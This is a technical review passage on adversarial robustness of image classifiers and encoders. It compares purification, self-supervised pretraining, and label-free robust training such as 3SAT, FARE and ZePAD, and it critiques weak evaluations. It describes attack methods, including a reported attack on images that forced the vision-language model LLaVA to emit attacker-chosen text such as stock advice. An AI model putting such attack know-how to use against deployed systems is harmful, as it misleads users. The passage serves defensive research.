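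The search can move the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2, 2.5 or 3. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a classifier that Hoang and colleagues trained on both original and purified images.

| Search radius | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

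Hoang and colleagues compare PurSAMERE's 69.08% with 39.16% for the best earlier purifier under an attacker who knows the random numbers. But they attacked PurSAMERE using BPDA with the identity as its substitute, while the 39.16% comes from Yiming Liu and colleagues, whose attacks Kassis and colleagues describe as using exact backpropagation. A second comparison lists DiffPure at 42.2% under a 200-step BPDA attack, but Du and colleagues measured 80% to 86% for DiffPure under BPDA and about 42% under exact gradients. The 42.2% therefore probably comes from an exact-gradient attack too, and PurSAMERE was tested with a much weaker attack than its competitors.

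The identity is also a poor approximation for this purifier, because a radius of 3 lets it move the input nearly twice as far as the longest perturbation within the budget. Accuracy under BPDA rises with the radius, which could be because a wider search removes more of the perturbation or because the approximation gets worse. Increasing the attack to 200 steps lowered accuracy only to 67.9% on 1,000 images, but extra steps can't correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

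Hoang and colleagues chose BPDA because the purifier contains an iterative search and steps that clip the image to its permitted range. Neither prevents an exact-gradient attack, because clipping has a derivative almost everywhere and checkpointing makes it practical to differentiate through the search. Du and colleagues differentiated through 1,500 steps of gradient descent on an energy function for 20 random draws at once, while PurSAMERE takes 232 steps and, being deterministic, needs only one draw. Their energy-based purifier is the closest precedent for PurSAMERE, since both move an image downhill on a learned measure of how unnatural it is. That purifier's accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA but 6.08% under exact gradients, so PurSAMERE's 69.08% is little evidence of how robust it is.

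## Pretrained self-supervised encoders without robust training

A defender who relies on an encoder does not alter the image. In the simplest case, they download an encoder trained without class labels, keep its weights fixed and train a linear probe on its features, adding nothing to resist attacks. This takes almost no extra work, because many developers already build classifiers this way. But these classifiers lose nearly all of their accuracy in white-box tests at the usual perturbation budgets.

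They are also easier to test than purifiers. Let h be the encoder and w_c the probe's weights for class c, whose score is w_c·h(x) plus a constant. An attacker who wants class c to overtake the correct class y needs the gradient

$$J_h(x)^{\top}(w_c-w_y)$$

where J_h is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the image. The encoder runs once, without a search or random numbers, so ordinary backpropagation gives this gradient exactly. PGD needs neither BPDA nor EOT.

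### A short feature vector is not a projection

A ResNet-50 encoder reduces an ImageNet picture from 150,528 numbers to 2,048 features. At any image, there are therefore at least 148,480 perpendicular directions in which a very small change leaves all the features the same. This gives some support to the idea that the encoder removes most of any perturbation, just as projection onto a low-dimensional subspace removes most random noise.

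But the number of features limits only how many directions can affect an encoder's output, not which ones. Projection onto the data manifold keeps changes along the manifold and removes those perpendicular to it, and an encoder can do the reverse. In the flat-subspace example, the weight vector w had a part of length 1 inside the subspace and a part of length 3 perpendicular to it. We can treat w·x as an encoder with a single feature. It compresses the image as far as possible, but a perturbation of length 1 along w still changes the feature by 3.16, while one inside the subspace changes it by at most 1. Natural images all lie in the subspace, so we can observe only the smaller sensitivity by comparing their features.

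Self-supervised training has the same limitation, because crops, colour changes and blurring mostly turn one plausible picture into another and hardly constrain how steeply the features change in directions in which natural images never vary. Adding random noise to the training images would not help much either, because in 150,528 dimensions a random perturbation typically moves a feature only 1/388 as far as the worst perturbation of the same length. *Adversarially-robust representation learning through spectral regularization of features* proposes a training penalty that acts on the network only up to the feature layer, because users of a self-supervised model discard the later layers.

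### Seven encoders and a supervised network

Çağatan and colleagues compared eight ResNet-50 networks, each with 23.5 million encoder parameters, and found a modest average advantage for the self-supervised models. All eight learned from the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, and only the supervised one used the labels. The other seven used SimCLR, MoCoV3, DINO, SwAV, BYOL, Barlow Twins and VICReg. BYOL uses a student and a teacher, as DINO does, while Barlow Twins and VICReg avoid collapse by making the features uncorrelated.

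The averages cover 18 attacks on single images and 16 kinds of universal perturbation. These attacks vary widely in strength, so the averages depend heavily on which ones are included. Every network kept between 66% and 73% accuracy when one pixel was changed, but at most 0.2% under two attacks that search for a small perturbation without a fixed limit on its size.

PGD results at a fixed budget are easier to interpret, and *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy) lists them separately. It gives ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 and 1 without a unit. These must be colour steps, since an attack that could change every value by a quarter of the full range would leave almost no accuracy. The table shows ImageNet accuracy under 40 steps of PGD.

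| Encoder | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 0.25/255 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.13% | 35.39% | 0.28% | 1.90% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.20% | 42.60% | 1.19% | 5.18% |
| VICReg | 71.26% | 42.60% | 1.20% | 5.15% |
| MoCoV3 | 74.57% | 42.56% | 0.82% | 4.79% |
| BYOL | 74.57% | 39.82% | 0.50% | 3.44% |
| SimCLR | 68.90% | 26.79% | 0.20% | 0.90% |
| SwAV | 75.27% | 26.73% | 0.14% | 0.69% |
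| DINO | 75.28% | 25.85% | 0.14% | 0.67% |

With perturbations of up to a quarter of a colour step, four self-supervised encoders are more accurate than the supervised network and three are clearly less accurate. At one full step, none of the self-supervised encoders has more than 1.2% accuracy. The usual ImageNet budget is four steps, which also allows every smaller perturbation, so their true robust accuracy can't be higher there. The strong adversarially trained network that Räber and colleagues tested had 65.12% accuracy under PGD at that budget.

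Two of the four successes may come from the same encoder. The results for Barlow Twins and VICReg differ by at most 0.05 percentage points on 16 of the 18 single-image attacks, which is hard to believe of two separately trained encoders. Çağatan and colleagues trained the probes for both models themselves, so they may have trained two probes on one encoder.

### Where the advantage appears and where it shrinks

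The next table compares the average score of the seven self-supervised models with the score of the supervised one. The score is accuracy for classification, overlap between predicted and true regions for segmentation (labelling every pixel), and mean average precision for detection (drawing boxes around objects). The encoder's weights stay fixed except in the fine-tuning row.

| Test under attack | Self-supervised average | Supervised |
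|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, single-image attacks | 30.7 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, universal perturbations | 41.9 | 38.0 |
| Transfer with linear probes | 36.2 | 31.2 |
| Transfer with fine-tuning | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 19.6 | 16.5 |
| Segmentation, CityScapes | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| Detection, INRIA Person | 18.1 | 18.0 |
| Detection, COCO | 16.7 | 12.3 |

On ImageNet, the self-supervised models' average advantage comes entirely from their results against universal perturbations. Against attacks fitted to each image, they do no better as a group, although MoCoV3 does better.

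The transfer tests keep the ImageNet encoders and train new probes on nine other datasets, including photographs of aircraft, food and pets. The self-supervised models lead by five points, but their clean accuracy is about four points higher too. The clearest success is on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, where MoCoV3 kept 14.79% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 and the supervised network kept 1.19%. On CIFAR-10, the supervised network was the most robust of the eight models at 0.25/255, with 36.51% accuracy, and no model kept more than 0.03% at 1/255.

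Fine-tuning, which adjusts the encoder's weights along with the classifier's for the new task, reduces the lead to half a point. It also changes which models are weak. For single-image attacks, the rank correlation between a model's loss of accuracy on ImageNet and its loss in transfer was 0.79 with linear probes but only 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations it stayed high, at 0.83 and 0.88, so these seem to exploit something that fine-tuning leaves in place. The single-image averages after fine-tuning call for some caution because the supplement prints identical rows for aircraft, cars and CIFAR-10, so readers cannot recompute them.

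Neither supervised nor self-supervised pretraining was consistently more robust in segmentation and detection. The supervised model was the least robust on COCO and Pascal VOC, but it beat five of the seven self-supervised models on CityScapes. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the parts of the system added for each task. However, *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attack using only the encoder can ruin segmentation.

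### Architecture, newer encoders and training length

DINO looks much more robust with a vision transformer than with a ResNet. A vision transformer is a network that divides the image into patches and compares them with one another. The larger one that Çağatan and colleagues tested, ViT-B, has about four times as many parameters as the ResNet-50. DINO's accuracy under PGD at 0.25/255 was 25.85% with the ResNet-50 and 57.89% with ViT-B. At 1/255 it rose from 0.14% to 8.36%, the study's best ImageNet result under PGD at that budget.

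MoCoV3 did not benefit in the same way. Its accuracy at 0.25/255 was 42.56% with a ResNet, 33.46% with a transformer of similar size and 45.10% with ViT-B. The study has no supervised transformer for comparison, so we can't tell how much of DINO's gain comes from training without labels. Averages over all the attacks are also unreliable for transformers, because one universal attack seems to have malfunctioned. It left all of them with exactly 0.10% accuracy, the rate of random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

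DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder start from higher clean accuracy but are hardly more robust at a full colour step.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 81.33% | 38.93% | 0.25% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 84.42% | 48.60% | 0.69% |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.58% | 45.33% | 1.92% |

Neither isolates the effect of the learning method. DINOv2 learned from over 140 million images, and its developers trained the smaller versions to imitate the largest one. The masked autoencoder's features work poorly with a linear probe, so its developers fine-tuned part of the network with labels. Its results also show how single-step attacks overstate robustness. Accuracy was 41.61% after one gradient step at 1/255, compared with 1.92% after 40 steps of PGD.

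The larger DINOv2 model is the more robust of the two here, but size may not help in general. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that the smallest of three DINOv2 encoders performed best under PGD at 8/255 in a system that detects defects in objects. The paper suggests that larger encoders turn small changes in the input into larger changes in the features. The system also included its own defence, so the comparison doesn't directly measure the robustness of the encoders.

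Longer training doesn't reduce robustness. When SwAV's training increased from 100 to 800 passes through the data, its accuracy under attack at 0.25/255 rose from 19.08% to 26.73%, and its clean accuracy rose by about three points. MoCoV3's accuracy under the same attack rose from 38.06% at 100 passes to 42.56% at 1,000. At 1/255, all these versions scored below 2%.

### CLIP and DINO at the usual budget

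CLIP is the clearest example of high clean accuracy without robustness. It learned from 400 million captioned images and needs no training on CIFAR-10, because it uses the embeddings of text phrases instead of the probe's weights. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) used undefended CLIP as the baseline for their defence, which alters CLIP's features. CLIP had 95.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

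The tests used AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, with 100 steps each, on 1,000 images. AutoAttack's other two attacks could not have lowered the accuracy, which was already 0.0%. At the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was also 0.0%. On ImageNet it fell from 74.9% to 0.0% at 4/255. Supervised networks in the same tests also fell to 0.0%, from 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 76.5% on ImageNet, so the two kinds of training gave the same accuracy at these budgets.

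Kowalczuk and colleagues found the same for DINO and DINOv2. They trained linear probes on fixed transformer encoders and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table also includes a second attack that uses the encoder but ignores the probe. STL-10 contains photographs from ImageNet in ten classes.

| Encoder and test | Clean accuracy | Attack on the features alone | PGD through the probe |
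|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| DINOv2, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 4% | 0% |
| DINOv2, CIFAR-100 | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO, STL-10 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv2, STL-10 | 99% | 20% | 0% |

### Attacks that ignore the final task

The attack on the features needs no labels and no knowledge of what the system is for. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

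and so moves the image's features as far as possible from their original place. The search has to start from a random perturbation, because the distance is smallest at δ = 0 and offers no useful gradient there. For very small budgets, the attack finds the directions in which the encoder is steepest. Anyone can run it against a public encoder and then use the altered image on any system built on that encoder, whose owner may have kept the probe secret.

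Most of these systems fail because the attack moves the features so far. For segmentation on Pascal VOC, Kowalczuk and colleagues trained a single linear layer on DINOv2's features. Attacking the features lowered its overlap score from 0.83 to 0.00, and an attack designed for segmentation lowered it to 0.01. For estimating the distance of objects from the camera, attacking the features raised the larger DINOv2 model's typical error from 0.46 to 1.29, and an attack designed for that task raised it to 2.74. Fine-tuning DINO with a method called DeACL made the features harder to move but gave little protection against attacks designed for the final task.

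An attack can move an encoder's features without changing the prediction. A linear probe with ten classes compares scores along at most nine independent directions in feature space, so a displacement perpendicular to all of them has no effect on its output. This may be why DINOv2 kept 20% on STL-10. With two classes only one direction matters, so an attacker who ignores the task should do worse. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) found a similar pattern in detectors of AI-generated images, which have only two classes. The detectors resisted PGD on the encoder's features quite well, but were much less resistant when the attacker trained a linear layer on those features and attacked through it.

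The same paper reports that no attack on a detector built on DINOv2 succeeded more than 62% of the time, even with white-box access, and attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's self-supervised features. That explanation is doubtful, because Kowalczuk and colleagues found that PGD through a linear probe succeeded on nearly every image for the DINOv2 encoders they tested. The detector's design or the attack settings are more likely reasons.

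An attacker can also compute one perturbation for all images. FG-UAP does this by exploiting how features in a network's last layers cluster around one mean per class, which allows a single perturbation to mislead the network on most images. It needs images but no labels. Çağatan and colleagues found that it reduced the accuracy of their eight ResNets to 1.0% to 4.3% on ImageNet. With linear probes, accuracy fell to 1.7% to 4.3% on photographs of food and 6.7% to 11.4% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Fine-tuned networks did little better on CIFAR-10, with 10.0% to 14.9%. The networks were more robust on images of textures, where even fixed encoders kept 19% to 27%.

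The success of other universal attacks varies more from one encoder to another. L4A targets the lowest layers, which detect simple features and change least in fine-tuning. Its basic version reduced ImageNet accuracy to 7.8% for SimCLR, 26.7% for the supervised network and 51.1% for DINO. These rates are not directly comparable with the PGD results because the supplement lists budgets only for PGD and its single-step relative. Researchers have designed defences specifically against such attacks, such as ZePAD, from *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026).

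### Do labels select fragile features?

Training without class labels removes the reward for fragile features that only help to predict a label. Consistent with this argument, *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features* (Mehlman and Narayanan, 2025) finds that contrastive features resist perturbations better than supervised ones. The PGD results at 0.25/255 partly support this finding. MoCoV3 beats the supervised network by seven points, but SimCLR, which is also contrastive, scores nearly nine points below the supervised network.

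Contrastive learning itself encourages an encoder to learn fragile features. The encoder has to match two altered views of the same image within a large batch, and a faint texture or a camera's noise pattern can help if it survives the cropping and recolouring. The loss rewards using such a pattern even if it is unrelated to the image's class.

The probe is also trained on labels. If the encoder's output contains both a robust feature and a fragile but highly predictive one, like A and B in the earlier two-feature example, ordinary training will put most of the weight on the fragile one. Çağatan and colleagues tried to measure the probe's role by comparing how far a one-step attack moves the class scores with how far it moves the features. A regression on two such ratios explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss among the eight models with linear probes. With so few models, two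 random predictors would explain 29% on average, which weakens this evidence. One of the ratios also depends on the scale of the features. Dividing every feature by ten and multiplying the probe's weights by ten leaves all predictions the same but makes that ratio ten times larger.

Other training choices matter at least as much as labels. Three successive versions of MoCo, a contrastive method that uses no labels, kept 17.96%, 24.14% and 42.56% at 0.25/255. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the extra layers that later versions place after the encoder during training, though batch size and image distortions also changed. BYOL kept 25.83% when trained without colour distortions and 39.82% with the full set of distortions, while its clean accuracy rose from 63.77% to 74.57%. The supervised network's 35.39% lies inside both ranges. The study compared the best public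 version of each self-supervised model with a standard supervised one. A fair test of the effect of labels would train both kinds of network with the same distortions, extra layers and number of passes.

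## Encoders trained against perturbations without labels

Adversarial training needs a loss for the attacker to raise, and that loss usually compares a prediction with a label. An encoder makes no predictions, but PGD can instead look for the perturbation that moves an image's features furthest, as in the attack that ruined segmentation with DINOv2. Training then changes the weights so that the features move less:

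$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|h_\theta(x+\delta)-h_\theta(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

An encoder that gives every image the same features has zero loss under this objective, so training on the objective alone can lead to collapse. Training must also include something that keeps the features informative. One approach adds the perturbations to ordinary contrastive learning. Another, feature matching, keeps the features close to those of a pretrained encoder.

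### Contrastive adversarial training

ACL, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2020, is the starting point for much of the contrastive work. It makes two views of each image, x̃ and x̃⁺, and minimises

$$\ell(\tilde x,\tilde x^{+})+\ell(\tilde x+\delta,\;\tilde x^{+}+\delta^{+})$$

where ℓ is a contrastive loss. PGD computes δ and δ⁺ separately, each to separate one view from its own perturbed copy. The first term is ordinary contrastive learning, and the second teaches the encoder to match the two views when both are under attack.

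*3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) compared this family of methods with supervised adversarial training. The table gives its results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. "Probe" means a linear probe on a fixed encoder. "Fine-tuned" means that adversarial training with labels then adjusted all the weights. DynACL and DynACL-AIR are successors to ACL. The supervised network is a RobustBench entry, so the perturbation budget is presumably that leaderboard's 8/255.

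| Method | Probe, clean | Probe, AutoAttack | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.32% | 37.62% | 82.11% | 49.46% |
| DynACL | 77.41% | 45.04% | 81.84% | 50.54% |
| DynACL-AIR | 78.08% | 45.17% | 82.14% | 50.60% |
| 3SAT | 89.14% | 49.73% | 93.55% | 66.79% |
| Supervised only | – | – | 84.59% | 55.54% |

Before 3SAT, the best of these methods had 50.60% robust accuracy even after fine-tuning with every label, five points below the supervised network. With a fixed encoder, the gap was ten points. Clean accuracy stayed below 83%, while ordinary contrastive learning generally exceeds 90%.

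Fang and colleagues blame the second term of ACL's loss, which matches two attacked views of the same picture. The views are distorted crops that may have little in common, such as part of a horse in different colours, so they are hard to match even before they are attacked. Training also differs from testing, where the attacker perturbs whole, natural-looking photographs rather than distorted crops. DynACL had already gained more than seven points with a linear probe by varying the strength of the distortions during training.

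### Training on undistorted images

3SAT keeps the distorted views for learning features and uses the original image x for learning robustness:

$$\ell(\tilde x,\tilde x^{+})+s(t)\,\ell(x,\;x+\delta),\qquad s(t)=\max\Big(0,\frac{t-W}{K-W}\Big)$$

Here t counts passes through the data, K is the total number of passes and W is the length of a warm-up without adversarial training. The method builds on BYOL, so ℓ is the squared distance between a student's and a teacher's normalised outputs, and no term pushes different images apart. Because an image and its perturbed copy are almost identical, the encoder can easily minimise the second term by collapsing. The weight s(t) therefore starts at zero and rises only as the encoder learns useful features. On CIFAR-100, a warm-up of 200 passes out of 1,000 raised clean accuracy from 51.06% to 57.89% and robust accuracy from 24.96% to 28.04%.

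3SAT needs one perturbation per image, whereas ACL needs two. Training it took 14.3 hours, compared with 29.4 hours for DynACL on the same graphics card. 3SAT also drops ACL's practice of normalising clean and perturbed images with separate statistics. When Fang and colleagues restored this practice, a linear probe reached 85.68% clean accuracy but only 15.61% robust accuracy with one set of statistics, and 72.37% clean and 38.42% robust accuracy with the other.

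They present the 66.79% result as the first time that self-supervised adversarial training has beaten supervised adversarial training. But the last stage of that experiment is supervised adversarial training, so it compares supervised training with and without a robust starting point. With the encoder fixed, 3SAT's robust accuracy was 49.73%, or 54.81% when the probe was also trained on perturbed images. The latter nearly matches the supervised network's robust accuracy, and clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher than the supervised network's.

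The fine-tuned result also needs an independent test, because a jump of 16 points over earlier methods is unusually large. It would put a small network trained on 50,000 photographs within seven points of the 73.71% robust accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with 300 million synthetic images, at almost the same clean accuracy. Bad gradients alone are an unlikely explanation, because AutoAttack includes a gradient-free search. The most useful result may be that fine-tuning with 1% of the labels, about 500 images, gave 83.33% clean and 52.25% robust accuracy.

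### Matching a frozen encoder

Contrastive adversarial training produces a new encoder with new features, and every classifier that used an old encoder has to be trained again. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoid this with a method called FARE. They start from CLIP's image encoder, keep a frozen copy φ₀, and train φ to minimise

$$L(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

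The target is the frozen encoder's output for the clean image, so training needs neither labels nor captions. The encoder can no longer minimise the loss by collapsing, that is, by giving every image the same features, because those features would be far from most of the targets. Since δ = 0 is a permitted perturbation, a small loss also means that clean images keep nearly the same features as before.

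This is why existing classifiers go on working. Suppose that a linear classifier, trained on the old features, has weights w_y for the correct class and w_c for another. Replacing the old features of the clean image with the new features of the attacked one changes the difference between the two scores by at most

$$\|w_y-w_c\|_2\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2$$

If the classifier's top class originally led by more than this, its prediction stays the same, whatever the classifier is used for. The same reasoning applies to the layer that passes CLIP's features to a language model, because its output hardly changes when its input hardly changes.

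CLIP classifies an image by comparing the cosines between its features and those of several captions. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that each cosine changes by at most twice the feature shift divided by the length of the original features. A shift of a tenth of that length allows a change of 0.2, while the cosines for right and wrong captions often differ by only a few hundredths. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee that FARE preserves CLIP's predictions, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

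The main alternative, TeCoA, uses labels to train CLIP's image encoder so that a perturbed ImageNet picture still matches the caption for its class. Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons why this disrupts other uses of the encoder. The loss involves only ImageNet's class names, so features that distinguish other things can drift. It also depends only on the feature vector's direction and ignores its length, which language models use too.

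### What FARE preserves and what it loses

Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over 13 other datasets, all measured with CLIP's text classifier. The attacks are AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, run for 100 steps each. The number beside each name is the perturbation budget used in training.

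| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Labels help TeCoA on ImageNet, the dataset they come from, where it is clearly more robust than FARE. On other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is about seven points higher. Its half-point lead in average accuracy under attack at 4/255 comes almost entirely from one two-class collection of tissue images, on which FARE scored 50.0% clean and 50.2% under attack. An encoder can get that result by giving every image the same label. Without this collection, the averages under attack are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9%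 for TeCoA.

FARE keeps features close to CLIP's originals only on images like those it trained on. On satellite photographs, which differ greatly from ImageNet images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4% after training at 2/255 and to 18.3% after training at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, FARE trained at 4/255 had 77.7% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for CLIP, and 34.6% accuracy under attack at 4/255. Its accuracy under attack on ImageNet was 33.3%, about half of what Räber and colleagues measured for a strong adversarially trained classifier.

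Schlarmann and colleagues also put the new encoder into LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, and changed nothing else. On one set of questions, accuracy on clean images fell from 74.5% to 68.3%. Accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose from 0.0% to 30.5%, which is still less than half the clean accuracy. They also tried to make LLaVA produce exact sentences chosen by the attacker, such as advice to sell one's stocks, using six target texts on 25 images each and 10,000 attack steps. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with CLIP and in none with FARE trained at 4/255.

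### Later robust CLIP encoders

FARE becomes unstable at larger perturbation budgets. In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found that clean accuracy fell sharply early in training at 8/255 and 10/255. This can happen because the loss measures only the worst perturbation. If the attacked features are far from their target, the clean features can drift almost as far without raising the loss.

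LORE adds a separate limit on that drift:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

A small second network sets a penalty for each image and learns to raise it where the encoder exceeds the limit. A larger ρ gives more robustness and less clean accuracy. Khodabandeh and colleagues report a better balance between the two than from adding the drift to FARE's loss with a fixed weight, and they also apply the method to DINOv2. They show that the limit keeps every cosine within 2√ρ of its old value. In one demonstration they use ρ = 0.1, for which this bound is 0.63. That guarantee is too weak to protect CLIP's predictions, so the evidence is again experimental.

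Several newer methods use text in training again. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's, and aligns their features with those of a third encoder. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) computes its training attacks against descriptions richer than a class name, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also uses text to guide its training attacks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) perturbs web images to raise CLIP's original contrastive loss. In its comparison over 14 datasets, clean accuracy is 62.03% for CLIP and 59.45% for FARE, a smaller drop than Schlarmann and colleagues found.

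Some of the lost clean accuracy may be inherent in the method. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that adversarially fine-tuned encoders react much less to random noise than CLIP does, and attributes this to lower sensitivity to fine variations in pixels. An encoder that ignores faint patterns will miss those that distinguish one aircraft model from another. On a set of aircraft photographs, FARE trained at 4/255 had 22.0% clean accuracy, compared with 31.8% for CLIP.

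All these methods change the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs robust training as well.

### Masked autoencoders

Masked autoencoding suggests another label-free attack, which raises the reconstruction error. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, hide 75% of an image's patches, perturb the visible ones and train the network to reconstruct the clean image. Their loss is

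$$\|x-x_{\mathrm{re}}\|_2^2+\lambda\,I(x+\delta,\,z)$$

up to a constant factor in the first term. Here x_re is the reconstruction, z is the encoder's output, and I estimates how much information z carries about the perturbed input. The first term rewards features that describe the clean picture, and the second penalises anything more, which should include the perturbation. APE-GAN kept its whole network as a purifier, but MIMIR keeps only the encoder and fine-tunes it with labels. Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier adversarial training on ImageNet, and robustness to attacks designed for their method.

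*AEMIM* (2024) attacks the encoder's features instead of the reconstruction. This targets the part that the final system will use, and skipping the decoder saves computation.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) found that perturbing the visible patches raised both clean accuracy and robustness, although adversarial training usually improves one while lowering the other. However, pretraining does not reliably help. Xu and colleagues cite one model that did no better than a network trained from scratch, and cases in which starting from CLIP made results worse.

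### ZePAD's three encoders

Fine-tuning a single encoder has reduced clean accuracy in nearly every method so far. ZePAD, from *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang), tries to avoid this loss by combining three encoders. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (2024) had earlier paired a clean encoder with an adversarial one.

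Two of ZePAD's encoders are public models pretrained by different self-supervised methods. The defender fine-tunes them on adversarial examples. The loss has a classification term, which uses labels, and a feature term with a weight of 20. The feature term penalises attack-induced changes in how the images in a set lie relative to one another. Increasing its weight from 1 to 20 raised average accuracy under attack from 47% to 80% over five encoders.

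The defender trains the third encoder on clean images from the task itself. Each encoder i has its own classifier, whose highest class probability is m_i. The system then averages the three sets of probabilities with weights

$$W_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k},\qquad c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

The rule therefore always blends the encoders instead of selecting one. It relies on the clean encoder being more confident on clean images and the other two being more confident on attacked ones. In a test with five encoders, its accuracy under attack was 77.74%, compared with 75.84% for a plain average.

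Lei and colleagues tested 11 pretraining methods on six datasets. The table shows averages over the 11 methods for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. "Alone" means the public encoder without ZePAD. The attack, AdvEncoder, uses a public encoder to compute perturbations of up to 10/255 without knowing the final task.

| Dataset | Clean, alone | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, alone | Attacked, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
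| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.57% | 22.41% | 78.27% |
| STL-10 | 82.63% | 82.51% | 52.03% | 73.13% |
| Animals-10 | 88.52% | 98.14% | 54.22% | 88.46% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.18% | 94.51% | 17.22% | 74.93% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.09% | 73.41% | 33.15% | 62.48% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.41% | 94.59% | 13.11% | 86.97% |

With encoders pretrained on ImageNet, ZePAD's average accuracy under attack was similar, between 62% and 87%. In these tests the defender had fine-tuned on the same dataset. When the defender fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and the task was different, accuracy under attack stayed about the same on STL-10 but fell to 59.47% on house numbers and 55.00% on traffic signs.

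### The "zero-sacrifice" claim

Clean accuracy fell in some cases, which the averages do not show. On CIFAR-10, it fell for four of the 11 pretraining methods, by up to 3.8 points, and on STL-10 it fell for six. In a second set of tests with ten pairs of public encoders, every pair lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 1.9 points on average.

The large gains elsewhere come from an uneven comparison. The encoder used on its own was never trained on house numbers, while ZePAD includes one encoder trained on them and two fine-tuned with their labels. Its rise from 66% to 95% therefore doesn't show that robustness came without a loss of accuracy. Showing that would require comparing ZePAD with three encoders trained on the same images and labels but without attacks.

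One experiment also suggests that much of the robustness arises because the attack targets only part of the system. On Animals-10, accuracy was 35.46% under an attack on DINO. Adding the other two encoders without adversarial training raised this to 59.40%, and adversarial training raised it further to 74.71%. About three fifths of the improvement came from adding encoders that the attack had not targeted.

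Lei and colleagues include what they call a white-box test, in which the attacker knows both public encoders. ZePAD's average accuracy ranged from 52.35% to 89.10% across the six datasets. But this attacker lacks the third encoder and doesn't attack the classifiers or the weighting rule, so no test covers an attack on the whole system. On four of the six datasets, accuracy was higher than against the less informed attacker. This may be because the two tests used different pairs of encoders, but a better-informed attack that does less damage is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe.

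The rule slightly improves accuracy against AdvEncoder but could make a direct attack easier. The third encoder is undefended, and an attack can drive an undefended network to near-certainty in a wrong answer. If it gives a wrong class 99% while both robust encoders give the correct class 65%, a typical confidence for a robust network, it gets 68% of the weight and the system is wrong. On a ten-class task, with the remaining probability spread evenly, the two robust encoders would each need about 86% confidence to outweigh it. Under a plain average, they would each need only 55%.

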